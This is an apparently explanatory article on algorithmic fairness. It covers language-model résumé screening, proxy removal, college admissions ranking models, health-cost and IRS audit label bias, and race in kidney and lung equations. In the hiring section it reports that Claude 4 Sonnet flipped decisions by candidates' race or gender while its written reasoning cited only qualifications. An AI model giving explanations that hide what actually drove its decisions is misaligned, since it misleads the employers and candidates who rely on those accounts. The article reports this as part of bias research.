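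The researchers then made the prompt more like one an employer might write. They added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in the interview rates. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's company description and they answered yes or no.

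**Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.** The gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but the gaps were of similar size after they removed the phrases. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the gaps under one prompt, but the gaps returned when the researchers added the instruction to be selective.

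The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer reading it would have found only ordinary comments about qualifications.

In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed the demographic signals and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). The colleges in each pair were in the same city and had roughly similar standing. Open models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges.

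A college signals more than race, so the models might have been responding to something else about these four colleges. The best evidence that race mattered comes from Karvonen and Marks, who found a pattern of activity inside the models that differed between Black and White people in a separate set of invented cases. Suppressing this pattern greatly reduced the models' preference for the historically Black colleges. Since the invented cases had nothing to do with these colleges, the models were probably connecting the colleges to race.

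Other experiments disagree about how large the bias is and whom it favours:

- Karvonen and Marks cite An and colleagues (2025), whose large study included job descriptions and locations and found race and gender gaps of only 1–2%.
- They also cite a 2024 benchmark called JobFair, which found bias against men, and Iso and colleagues (2025), who compared gender, race and education and documented bias by educational background.
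- *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) examined résumé summaries instead of interview decisions. Changing a candidate's race altered the summaries more than changing gender did. For the model Mixtral 8x7B, about 17% of the statistical tests for race found a significant difference, while almost none did for gender in any model. A different summary could help or hurt the candidate.
- Sharma cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that language models gave consistently worse outcomes to speakers of African American English on the basis of dialect alone. Kondapally and colleagues (2026) found that this bias grows when a model compares texts in different dialects side by side.

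The findings on names and dialect may both be right. Developers have worked hard to stop models from penalising people with typically Black names, and may have overcorrected, while paying less attention to dialect. No experiment here tests that explanation directly. If it is correct, the same applicant could gain from their name or college and lose from their writing style.

Removing names would therefore help different people in different systems. In Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts, it would reduce an advantage for Black and female candidates, and a line about Howard University could restore some of it. If a model penalised dialect, removing the name would leave the penalty in place. The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

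These experiments test whether a signal of race changes a decision by comparing résumés that differ only in that signal. They can't show what share of interviews each group would get in a real pool of applicants, whose qualifications also differ.

### Removing proxies and what it costs

The bluntest method is to delete proxies one at a time. Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly removed the column most strongly correlated with the protected attribute until their second model could predict that attribute no better than chance. This also discards any information in the deleted columns that helped predict outcomes among members of the same group.

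Sharma proposes adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it. A program calculates a correction from a person's other columns and adds it to the proxy. It is trained to keep the corrections small while breaking up the pockets where one group is concentrated. The program needs data on people's groups during training but not when it scores someone new.

Sharma tried this on 2018 census data from California, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Education counted as a proxy for the census category "some other race" because that group made up an unusually large share of people without a high-school diploma. Sharma set B at only 3, and education barely reached the threshold. Deleting education lowered the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly from 89.6% to 88.7%. One version of the adjustment kept 51% to 89% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost, depending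 on how strongly it altered the column. In simulations where the proxies were strong predictors, adjustment kept 68% to 90%.

The method is seriously limited because its correction depends only on columns that the model still receives. If the original value is 30 and the correction is −12, the model gets 18 along with everything needed to work out the −12, so it can recover the 30. The adjusted column and the other columns together therefore contain exactly the same information about the outcome and group membership as before. A flexible enough model with enough data would make the same predictions with or without the adjustment.

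Sharma acknowledges that the method deals only with what a single column reveals by itself, and that several columns together can still reveal a person's group. A developer who wants to know whether the adjustment has hidden someone's race should retrain the second model on all the inputs. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

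Karvonen and Marks remove information about race and gender inside the language model. For race, they first run the model on matched texts about people of different races and average its internal activity for each race. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and a text's position along it indicates how strongly the model associates the text with one race or the other. When the model reads a new résumé, the program moves the résumé's position to the midpoint between the two averages at each layer of the model. It does the same for gender.

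This brought the gaps in interview rates below 2.5 points in every setting they tested, and usually below 1 point. It also worked on the college line, even though the program had learned its directions from names. Scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models, by 1.1 points for a third and by 3.7 points for the smallest. In settings that had shown no bias, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

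MMLU doesn't measure how well a model chooses employees, so the method's effect on the quality of hiring decisions is still unknown. The researchers tested only Black and White candidates and only men and women. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which employers who use a commercial model over the internet don't normally have. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), which Karvonen and Marks cite, removed about half of the racial bias in two small models and worked poorly when the prompts changed.

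### Strong proxies with small gaps

A model can treat groups alike even when its data reveal each person's group almost perfectly. The table shows how well Ceccon and colleagues' second model guessed an attribute, alongside the gap that a blind model produced. The gap is the difference between groups in the share of actual positives that the blind model finds, such as the share of sick patients it identifies as sick.

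| Data and attribute | Pairs the second model ranks correctly (%) | People with the outcome, by group (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 99.8 | 41 and 40 | 1 |
| High income, marital status | 98.9 | 45 and 7 | 36 |
| High income, gender | 93.5 | 31 and 11 | 8 |
| No reoffending, race | 69.4 | 61 and 48 | 17 |
| Employment, race | 68.2 | 57 and 50 | 5 |

An X-ray reveals a patient's sex, but men and women in the data had chest disease at nearly the same rate, so sex was almost useless for predicting disease. Marital status was about as easy to guess, but the gap between married and unmarried people was 36 points, because married people were far more likely to have high incomes.

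The gap between groups can be fairly large even when the remaining data reveal little about race or gender. Race was hard to guess from the reoffending data, yet the gap there was twice as large as the one for gender in the income data. A criminal record, for example, can be more common in one group and predict the outcome in both, which produces a gap even if the model can't identify anyone's race.

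Strong proxies do much more harm when the labels are wrong for one group. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled as healthy a fifth of the women with a disease in the X-ray training data, the gap rose from 1 point to 9. When they relabelled all of them, it reached 48. The same complete relabelling for the disadvantaged racial group in the employment data, where race was hard to guess, raised the gap only from 5 points to 9. Because the X-rays revealed sex, the model could learn to miss disease in women while still finding it in men. In the employment data, the model could not tell the groups apart well enough to confine the error to one of them.

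## What happens at the cut-off: evidence from college admissions

Removing race or gender can change thousands of predicted scores without changing any decisions, because a person's outcome changes only when their score crosses the cut-off. When places are few, a small change in scores can greatly reduce a group's share of them. Selective American colleges are a clear example because they have far more strong applicants than places, and many considered race until the Supreme Court ruled against the practice in 2023.

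### Why small changes matter more when places are few

Suppose the scores of two groups follow the same bell curve, and blinding lowers every score in the smaller group by a fifth of a standard deviation, or 20 points on a test with a standard deviation of 100. If that group is small, the cut-off hardly moves.

| Share of all applicants selected | Selected per 1,000 group members, before | After | Loss |
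|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 421 | 16% |
| 20% | 200 | 149 | 26% |
| 5% | 50 | 33 | 35% |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 42% |

The loss grows because a bell curve thins out quickly at the top, so people who only just clear a high cut-off make up a large share of those above it. A group that starts with few members near the top loses an even larger share of its selected members. If the group's average had been half a standard deviation lower, the number selected at the 5% cut-off would fall from 16 to 10 per 1,000, a loss of 40%.

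A large percentage fall at a very selective institution may affect fewer people than a small one at an institution that admits most applicants. In the table, 79 people per 1,000 lose a place when half of all applicants get in, but only about four do when 1% get in.

### Retraining a college's ranking model without race

In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) tested what deleting race does to a model that ranks college applicants. They used 59,833 applications to a highly selective, engineering-focused American university. Staff there used to read applications in order of test scores. After the university made test scores optional, it ordered applications by a machine-learning model's scores instead.

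Trained staff still make the final admissions decisions, using essays and recommendation letters among other things, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a later study of the same institution. But the order in which they read files could matter even if they judge every file the same way. Based on conversations with the admissions office, Lee and colleagues assume that staff add good applicants to the class as they find them, so the class may be full before staff reach equally good applicants further down the ranking. The researchers could not measure how often this happens.

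The researchers trained their model on three years of applications to predict whether the college admitted each applicant, then used it to rank the 15,540 people who applied in 2022–23. The model, a large set of decision trees, started with 302 inputs, which did not include transcripts or recommendation letters. The top 20% formed the pool that the admissions office would want to read first.

They then retrained the model three times: without the 12 columns on race and ethnicity, without the column for intended major, and without 29 columns that applicants can't control, including race, sex, citizenship, parents' education and type of school. "Underrepresented minority" here means Black, Latino, Native American or Pacific Islander. The table shows the make-up of each top pool, in percent.

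| Model | Underrepresented minority | Low income | First in family to attend college | Admitted or waitlisted by the college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 53 | 31 | 27 | 47 |
| Without race | 20 | 26 | 26 | 49 |
| Without intended major | 52 | 32 | 29 | 46 |
| Without uncontrollable inputs | 15 | 16 | 11 | 46 |

Deleting race cut the share of underrepresented minorities by 62%. Deleting intended major hardly changed it, although the college can admit only so many people to popular subjects such as computer science. Deleting a relevant column therefore does not always cause such a fall.

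Underrepresented minorities were 16% of applicants, so their shares of the top pool imply that the aware model selected about 65% of them and 11% of everyone else, while the blind model selected about 25% and 19%. Blinding moved roughly 1,000 of the pool's approximately 3,100 places from underrepresented minorities to other applicants, and it brought the two groups' selection rates much closer together. As in the hiring study, which model looks more equal depends on the goal.

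Lee and colleagues conclude that the blind model's pool was less diverse but not meaningfully stronger academically. Among applicants who submitted test scores, the average rose by a small but statistically significant amount, from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile. That is about the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT, a college entrance test scored out of 1600.

But an average over the whole pool understates the difference between the newcomers and the people they replaced. If a third of the pool turned over and everything else stayed the same, the newcomers would have scored roughly 30 SAT points higher. That gap is still modest, and test scores are only one measure of academic merit. About a third of applicants in the years after the change did not submit any scores.

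The differences between the models also depended on the cut-off. As the bell-curve example suggests, they shrank when the researchers enlarged the top pool, and they disappear once the pool includes everyone.

### How much of a place in the top pool is luck

A model trained on a slightly different sample of past applicants would rank new applicants slightly differently. To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues trained each model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same records. They counted an applicant's outcome as consistent if at least 97.5% of the resulting models gave the same outcome.

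| | Consistently in the top pool | Consistently outside it | Depends on the resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| With race | 9% | 60% | 31% |
| Without race | 5% | 53% | 42% |

The pool holds 20% of applicants, so even with race included, fewer than half of its places went to people who would have been chosen under almost any resample. With race removed, that share fell to a quarter.

The researchers summarise this randomness by the chance that two of the models, picked at random, disagree about an applicant. If M₁ of M models put the applicant in the top pool and M₀ leave them out, then

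chance of disagreement = 2M₁M₀ / (M(M − 1))

The average chance of disagreement was 39% higher without race, probably because race was a strong predictor of past admission at this college. Without it, more applicants would have scores near the cut-off, where small changes in the model's weights decide the outcome. Randomness rose for Asian, White, Hispanic and multiracial applicants but fell slightly for Black applicants, because the blind models more consistently left them out of the top pool.

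Lee and colleagues also combined 500 models with race and 500 without, and found 66% more disagreement in the mixture than among the models with race. This figure includes both luck and the policy's intended effect. If every model with race picks an applicant and every model without race rejects her, her outcome counts as highly arbitrary, although neither policy left it to chance. According to the formula, about 20 of the 66 percentage points arise because the models without race are more random, and the other 46 or so come from applicants whose chances the policy changed.

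### The effect fades at less selective colleges

Data from one engineering college can't show what would happen across a country. *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* (Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria, 2025) uses profiles that applicants posted on an online service, with their grades, test scores, race and admission results. Its main analysis covers about 535,000 people who applied between 2012 and 2020. The researchers sorted colleges into five tiers by their students' average SAT score and estimated how much each tier's decisions depended on race.

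They then simulated race-blind admissions by treating every applicant as White and adjusting each college's cut-off to keep its expected number of admitted students the same. In the top tier, 34 colleges with about 3% of all students, the Black share of admitted students fell by 38% and the Hispanic share by 27%. The White share rose by 8%, the East Asian share by 9% and the South Asian share by 19%. The average SAT score rose by 10 points.

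In the second tier, the Black share fell by 25% and the Hispanic share by 13%. In the third tier, the shares fell by 6% and 5% respectively. The researchers found no meaningful racial preference in the bottom two tiers, which enrol more than three-quarters of students.

The cut-off explains part of this pattern. Race-conscious admissions raised a Black applicant's average chance of admission by 16 percentage points in the top tier and 15 in the second. Because the top tier admitted far fewer people, the increase nearly doubled the chance of getting in there, but raised it by less than half in the second tier. Further down, removing race has little effect, mainly because colleges gave it little weight.

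The fall in the top tier is much smaller than the 62% that Lee and colleagues found, probably because of how strongly this particular college had favoured underrepresented applicants and because a reading pool differs from an admitted class. The difference in method doesn't explain the gap, since it should have the opposite effect. Sirolly and colleagues kept all the other weights fixed, as in Pope and Sydnor's averaging method. Lee and colleagues retrained their model, which can shift some of the advantage that race had given to other columns and so should make the fall smaller.

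Estimates for other selective institutions vary just as widely. Sirolly and colleagues cite estimates by Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom that removing racial preferences would cut the Black share of admitted students by 72% at Harvard. At the University of North Carolina, the estimated drop was 88% among out-of-state students and 36% among in-state students.

The national estimates have weaknesses too. Applicants chose whether to report their results and seem to have reported acceptances more often than rejections. Of the reported applications to top-tier colleges, 23% succeeded, compared with 13% in official data. The data also lack family income and neighbourhood, so the estimated effect of race includes any preference for other characteristics correlated with race. Borghesan's model, which allows applicants to change how hard they study and whether they apply, predicts a 19% fall in the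 share of underrepresented minorities across all colleges, while Sirolly and colleagues found a fall mainly at top-tier colleges.

### Ending a preference or worsening a forecast

Both studies model past admission decisions, which colleges made when they could favour applicants from underrepresented groups. At Lee and colleagues' college, these groups made up 16% of applicants and 51% of those admitted. A model trained on such decisions learns the preference, and deleting race largely stops the model from repeating it. The 62% fall therefore mostly reflects the old preference and doesn't show that the blind model is worse at identifying students who would do well.

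As a partial check on this, Lee and colleagues changed the label, training the models to predict who had been admitted or waitlisted. Only 21% of that group were underrepresented minorities. The model that used race then put fewer underrepresented minority applicants in the top pool, but removing race still reduced their share.

Testing whether removing race or gender makes predictions less accurate requires a measure of performance, such as college grades. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) studied college admissions in *Algorithmic Fairness* and concluded that including race can improve both equity and efficiency. They advise colleges that want a more diverse class to keep the prediction unchanged and set a different cut-off for each group.

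*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes how a college could predict every applicant's grade average, rank Black and White applicants on separate lists, and admit Black applicants from the top of their list until it reaches its diversity target. The college could then calculate how much meeting the target lowers average grades.

A model that uses race can weight a test score or a school differently for applicants of different races, so it can rank applicants more accurately within each group. The college can then admit more Black students without a greater loss in the academic performance of the admitted class.

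*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* illustrates this with two applicants who both scored 1,100 on the SAT, one from a wealthy Chicago suburb and one from a poor neighbourhood on the city's South Side. The second student probably had to overcome much more to reach that score, but a model without information about background has to treat the scores alike. The example is about poverty as much as race. If the file includes neighbourhood and family income, a model that excludes race can already make much of the distinction, and adding race helps only with the part those factors miss.

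The argument for keeping race also depends on being free to set separate cut-offs by race. Under a single cut-off, a more accurate model can make selection less equal. In Yang and Dobbie's pretrial simulation, for instance, including race lowered the Black share of those released. An organisation that is allowed to use race in the prediction but not in the cut-off could therefore make more accurate predictions without selecting a more diverse group.

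### When is it right to leave an input out?

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the argument by modelling a planner who wants good selections and also cares about equality between groups. If she controls both the prediction model and the cut-offs, her concern for equality doesn't affect how she trains the model. She gives it every input that helps prediction, including group membership, and sets lower cut-offs for a disadvantaged group if she wants to select more of its members. This holds even when the recorded outcome is biased, as long as it contains some useful information, because she can set the cut-offs to correct for the bias she believes exists.

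The conclusion changes when private firms build the models and some of them want to discriminate. If a regulator can't inspect the models, letting firms use more characteristics improves their predictions but gives prejudiced firms more ways to screen people out. Banning some inputs, as blinding does, is then a reasonable safeguard. The case for a ban weakens as inspection improves, and if firms have to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can again allow any input that predicts the outcome. Rambachan and colleagues assume for this part of the analysis that the groups are equally productive once the other characteristics are known.

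In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) ask when banning an input is a mistake no matter how one weighs accuracy against fairness. They define accuracy as low error rates for both groups and fairness as a small gap between those rates. In their setup, a designer can ban an input or blur it, for example by replacing exact test scores with broad bands. Someone else then builds the most accurate model from the remaining information.

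Their answer depends on whether the permitted inputs are "group-balanced", meaning that the best rule for each group makes fewer errors for that group than for the other. Suppose the best rule for group A gives error rates of 10% in A and 30% in B, and the best rule for B gives the reverse. Without group identity, the fairest compromise is to choose between the rules at random, which gives 20% in both groups. With group identity, each group gets its own rule and both rates drop to 10%. When inputs are group-balanced, excluding group identity makes every designer worse off.

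Inputs may instead be "group-skewed", perhaps because tests measure ability more accurately in A than in B. The same rule might then be best for both groups, with errors of 10% in A and 30% in B, and knowing the group couldn't lower either rate. A designer who wanted to close the gap could only use that information to make decisions about A deliberately worse, until both rates were 30%. A designer who wanted the lowest possible error for the worse-off group would lose nothing from a ban.

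This result supports Kleinberg and colleagues' argument in the balanced case but limits it in the skewed one. It doesn't settle the admissions debate, because equal error rates are a different goal from a diverse class. The theorem also compares a ban with the best possible blurring of the inputs, which may not be available to an organisation that can only keep or delete the race column.

Liang and colleagues also conclude that if a college may use race, removing test scores makes every designer worse off, as long as the scores affect some decisions. Banning the use of race could give some designers a good reason to remove the scores too. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) uses this framework to provide a statistical test of whether fully excluding an input is optimal. An organisation could apply the test to its own data only if it has recorded people's groups.

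### Using proxies on purpose

A college that can't consider race can still give more weight to things that correlate with it, such as neighbourhood, family income or rank within a high school. Economists call this deliberate use of proxies colour-blind affirmative action. It usually lowers the academic qualifications of admitted students more than considering race directly does.

Suppose a college with 100 places wants 10 more minority students. If it can consider race, it admits the 10 best minority applicants below the cut-off and turns away the 10 weakest majority applicants above it. If it can only favour applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and half of the extra people it admits belong to the minority, it has to replace at least 20 people. It must go further down the list to fill those places, and it passes over strong minority applicants who live elsewhere.

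Chicago sorts its neighbourhoods into tiers by socioeconomic disadvantage and reserves places at its selective high schools for the highest-scoring applicants in each tier. Liang and colleagues cite Ellison and Pathak (2021), who compared such geographic plans with plans that consider race explicitly. At the two most selective schools, a plan that considered race could have produced the same minority representation with about a quarter of the fall in admitted students' scores. Although the tiers are based on disadvantage, they were also less effective than racial quotas at increasing the number of low-income students.

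Percent plans guarantee a university place to students near the top of their high-school class. Florida's covers the top 20%, while California's began with the top 4%. They depend on segregation, because a top student at a mostly Black school will probably be Black. Sirolly and colleagues summarise two studies of their effects:

- Long (2004) simulated a national guarantee for the top 10%. It made up only 18% of the fall in minority share that followed a ban on racial preferences, or 38% at the most selective tenth of colleges. Most of the minority students who qualified would have got in anyway.
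- Bleemer (2023) found that California's percent plans and its broader review of applications raised the share of underrepresented and low-income students in the state's university system by no more than about 4%. Affirmative action had raised the enrolment of underrepresented minorities by 20%, and by 60% at the more selective campuses.

Preferences based on income have a similar problem. Kane (1998) found that only about one in six high-achieving, low-income students was from an underrepresented minority. Levine and Reber (2023) estimate that selective colleges would have to spend $8 billion more a year on financial aid, an 80% increase, to maintain existing diversity through preferences for low-income students.

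Making test scores optional also reverses little of the fall in Black and Hispanic shares. In Sirolly and colleagues' simulation, the Black share at top-tier colleges fell by 38% when race was removed and by 34% when test scores were also made optional. The Hispanic share fell by 27% and 21%, respectively. The simulation assumes that colleges treat applicants who withhold a score as if they had the average score for their grades, and that applicants withhold scores below that average. The effect would be smaller if colleges were more suspicious of missing scores.

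### Enrolment after the ban

The first classes admitted after the 2023 ruling started college in the autumn of 2024. Lee and colleagues, citing a September 2024 tracker from Education Reform Now, describe the early results as mixed. Many selective colleges reported enrolling fewer underrepresented minority students, some of them far fewer, but others did not.

A change in who applied probably doesn't explain the falls. Sirolly and colleagues cite a study of data from the Common App, a shared application system, that found no meaningful change in the racial make-up of applicants in 2023–24 beyond earlier trends (Kim and colleagues, 2024). Studies of California's earlier ban also found little sign that it discouraged strong minority applicants.

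Colleges, however, do change how they choose. Some University of California campuses gave test scores less weight after the state's ban, and colleges in Texas made similar changes after a court ruling there. Since 2023, applicants have also been able to write about their identity in essays, and colleges can give more weight to economic background. The simulations assume that colleges remove race and change nothing else, so steady enrolment at one college doesn't disprove the predicted effect, because the college may have offset it in other ways.

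Enrolment figures also depend on where students decide to go. If a leading college rejects a minority applicant it would have admitted before the ban, she may enrol at a slightly less selective one and raise its minority share. Differences in enrolment between colleges can therefore reflect this movement as well as each college's response to the ban.

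## When the recorded outcome is itself skewed: health care and tax audits

A model learns to predict its label, which may differ from what the organisation cares about. A hospital may want to find the patients who most need help but train its model on what patients cost. If the mismatch is larger for one group than for another, the model has label bias. Deleting race from the inputs doesn't fix label bias, because the error is in the label. Two large American systems never used race, yet changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the people selected in one, and reversed the gap between Black and other people in the second.

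### A health-cost model without race

American health systems run programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments for patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial models to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, these models score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one widely used model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital.

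The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit from the programme.

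Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients.

However, the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Both findings can be true because Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' behaviour may have kept Black patients from getting as much care.

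Adding race to this model would probably have changed little, because the model predicted costs, and Black patients cost only 3–4% more than White patients with the same score. Even if it had predicted every patient's costs perfectly, it could still have underestimated how sick Black patients were.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at that threshold were equally sick. The share of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could be expected to match that figure, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted.

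### Three labels, same inputs

Training new models on different labels is a fairer test of what a hospital could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three such models, all without race as an input, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. All figures are percentages.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
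|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The patients selected this way accounted for about a quarter less of total spending and 40% more of the chronic illness. An insurer that cares only about spending might still prefer the cost label, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes don't reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration, which the other two labels come closer to measuring.

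The chronic-conditions label may also be biased. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so someone who rarely sees a doctor can look healthier than they are. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, even the 26.7% figure is too low.

The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, again without using race. The doctors who reviewed referrals had corrected much less of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with similar scores.

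### Measuring a tax-audit gap without recorded race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't collect taxpayers' race, so it can't use race to decide whom to audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues nevertheless estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024) that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They studied about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and about 780,000 audits.

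They first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose that 12% of taxpayers are Black, and that one taxpayer has a first name twice as common among Black people as among others, a surname three times as common, and a home in a neighbourhood where Black people are four times as likely as others to live. Multiplying the starting odds of 12 to 88 by 2 × 3 × 4 gives odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% chance that the taxpayer is Black. This calculation assumes that the three clues are independent within each racial group, which is not quite true.

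The researchers then used these probabilities in two ways. The first method counts a taxpayer with a 77% chance of being Black as 77% of a Black taxpayer and 23% of a non-Black one. It gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. This method tends to understate the gap, because some audits of Black people count towards the non-Black rate.

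The other method measures how steeply the audit rate rises with a taxpayer's probability of being Black, and it gives a gap of 1.34 points. It tends to overstate the gap because names and neighbourhoods are also related to income, which affects audits. To check that the true gap lies between the two estimates, Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race. For taxpayers as a whole, the first method understated the gap and the second overstated it, as expected.

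### What the tax agency was looking for

Most of the gap came from people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. The IRS audited 1.45% of EITC claimants and 0.31% of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, but Elzayn and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the overall gap to that. Over two-thirds came from the IRS auditing Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants (3.00% versus 1.04%).

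The IRS selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns it audited through an automated programme designed to find credits that people had claimed but weren't entitled to. To see whether that goal mattered, the researchers used audits of randomly chosen returns, which the IRS conducts for research. Because these returns were chosen at random, the researchers also had data on errors by people the ordinary system would have passed over. They ranked the claimants' returns in four ways and each time selected the top 1.45%, to match the IRS's overall audit rate. The audit rates in the table use the lower estimate of the racial gap.

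| Returns selected by | Black claimants audited (%) | Other claimants audited (%) | Average underreported tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS in 2014 | 3.00 | 1.04 | – |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84 | 1.09 | $5,952 |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31 | 1.23 | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45 | 1.71 | $10,164 |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74 | 1.63 | $22,578 |

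The IRS can't know the actual errors before an audit, so those two rows are benchmarks, while the rows based on predictions show what it might achieve. Predicting overclaimed credits produced nearly the same racial gap as the IRS's own selection, but predicting all underreported tax reversed the gap.

Auditors find different mistakes depending on which of the two goals they pursue. Overclaimed credits often involve a child whom the taxpayer isn't allowed to claim. About 27% of Black claimants' returns had such an error, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. The rules may explain part of the difference, because they generally prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even one they help support, and marriage is less common among Black Americans. The largest amounts of underreported tax came from people, few of them Black, who hid so much business income that they appeared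 to qualify for the credit.

The hospital's label and the tax agency's label were flawed in different ways. Medical spending was a poor measure of illness, whereas an overclaimed credit is a real error that auditors can verify, but only one kind of error. The broader label would not make audit rates equal, since the IRS would audit other claimants at almost four times the rate of Black claimants. The change would shift the burden of audits to people who owed more.

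The IRS has reasons to focus on credits. High audit rates for EITC claimants go back to a 1997 political deal that preserved the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement. The improper share of EITC payments rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. These audits are also cheap, costing the IRS about $23 per EITC return, or about $370 if the return had substantial business income.

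By those figures, switching to total underreporting would raise the average cost of an audit by about $310 and the average amount detected by about $4,200. The switch looks worthwhile, even though the IRS wouldn't collect everything it detected. But with the same number of examiners, it would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

The label doesn't explain the whole disparity. Ranking returns by *predicted* overclaims selected Black claimants at 2.6 times the rate of others, compared with 1.9 times when returns were ranked by *actual* overclaims. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that some inputs, such as records used to infer who has custody of a child, may predict less well for one group than for another.

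In May 2023, the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial review supported the finding that it audited Black taxpayers at higher rates. That September, he announced changes to how the agency selected EITC returns for audit and a substantial cut in mail audits focused on refundable credits. The study's data end with the 2018 tax year, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

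### Removing race from kidney and lung equations

In some medical cases, removing race as an explicit input gave Black patients more access to care. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. According to ConsultantLive, older equations raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16–18%, which made their kidneys seem healthier.

In the transplant rules described by SRTR, the American registry of transplant recipients, patients could qualify for waiting time once their estimated kidney function fell to 20. With this adjustment, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 could receive about 21 and have to get sicker before starting to accrue waiting time.

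OPTN, which runs the national transplant waiting list, banned race-based estimates in July 2022. The following January, it began requiring hospitals to review their waiting lists and backdate the waiting time of Black patients whom the old equations had held back. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time, according to HealthDay's report on a 2026 study by Khazanchi and colleagues. In an early report, UNOS, which administered the list, put the median gain at 1.7 years.

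The American Kidney Fund reports that the policy was associated with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients. Kidneys are scarce, so some of those transplants probably meant longer waits for other people. Removing race from the equation helped future patients but couldn't restore the waiting time that others had already lost, because restoring it required hospitals to know which patients were Black.

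Equations for lung function are harder to judge. They predict how much air a healthy person of a given age, sex and height can blow out, and a patient's test result is compared with that prediction. The 2012 reference equations also used race and predicted lower values for Black people, so a reading that counted as impaired for a White person could count as normal for a Black person. A 2022 version removed race.

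Managed Healthcare Executive (2024) reports the projected effects of the switch in the United States. Obstructive impairment includes asthma and similar diseases. Nonobstructive impairment is a less specific finding that often leads to more tests.

| Group | Change in people classified with obstructive impairment | Change in people classified with nonobstructive impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +110,000 | +2.34 million |
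| Hispanic | +349,000 | −1.37 million |
| White | +2.1 million | −5.37 million |

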